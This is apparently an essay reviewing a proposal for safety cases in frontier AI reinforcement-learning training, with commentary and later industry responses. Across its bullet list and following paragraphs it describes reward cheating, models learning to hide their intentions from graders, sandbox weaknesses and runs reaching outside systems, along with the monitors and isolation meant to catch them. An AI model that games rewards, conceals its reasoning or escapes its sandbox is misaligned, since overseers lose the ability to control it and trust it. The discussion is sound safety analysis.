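OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea before deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers justify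 training as well as release, but here a leading developer proposes this for its own runs.

The guidelines cover what the model learns, where it can act and who is watching. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them:

- Developers review tasks for rewards that encourage cheating, and penalize attempts to exploit them.
- Graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions.
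- Versions of the model from the current run test the sandboxes for weaknesses.
- A live monitor alerts a person and can pause the run before harm occurs.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million reaches an outside system, a developer would need about three million independent runs without such an event. Large laboratories produce enough runs, but the model changes throughout training, so results from an earlier version may not hold for a later one. Testing the sandboxes with recent versions of the model reduces this problem but does not remove it.

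In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the proposal far better than current practice but doubts it would be enough for sufficiently advanced systems. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. He quotes Sean Heelan's stricter view that a laboratory should go ahead with reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee not to interfere with anyone else's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the laboratory paid for it. That seems reasonable for a brief service failure, but compensation is a poor remedy for irreversible harm.

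By November, OpenAI had moved closer to Heelan's position. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach. It also says that sandboxing alone is not enough, and OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools. Isolation makes online training less dangerous, but the model then first encounters the live internet after training, much as an offline policy first encounters the real environment at deployment. A model that has only encountered imitations of real systems could also mistake a real system for another imitation.

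On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared rules. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would therefore be a poor guide to what a model has learned by acting.

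InfoCom also reported on 1 December that Anthropic had decided, independently of any incident, to delay pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Models take no outside actions during pretraining on text, so such a delay would mainly give more time to prepare for the stages when they begin to act.
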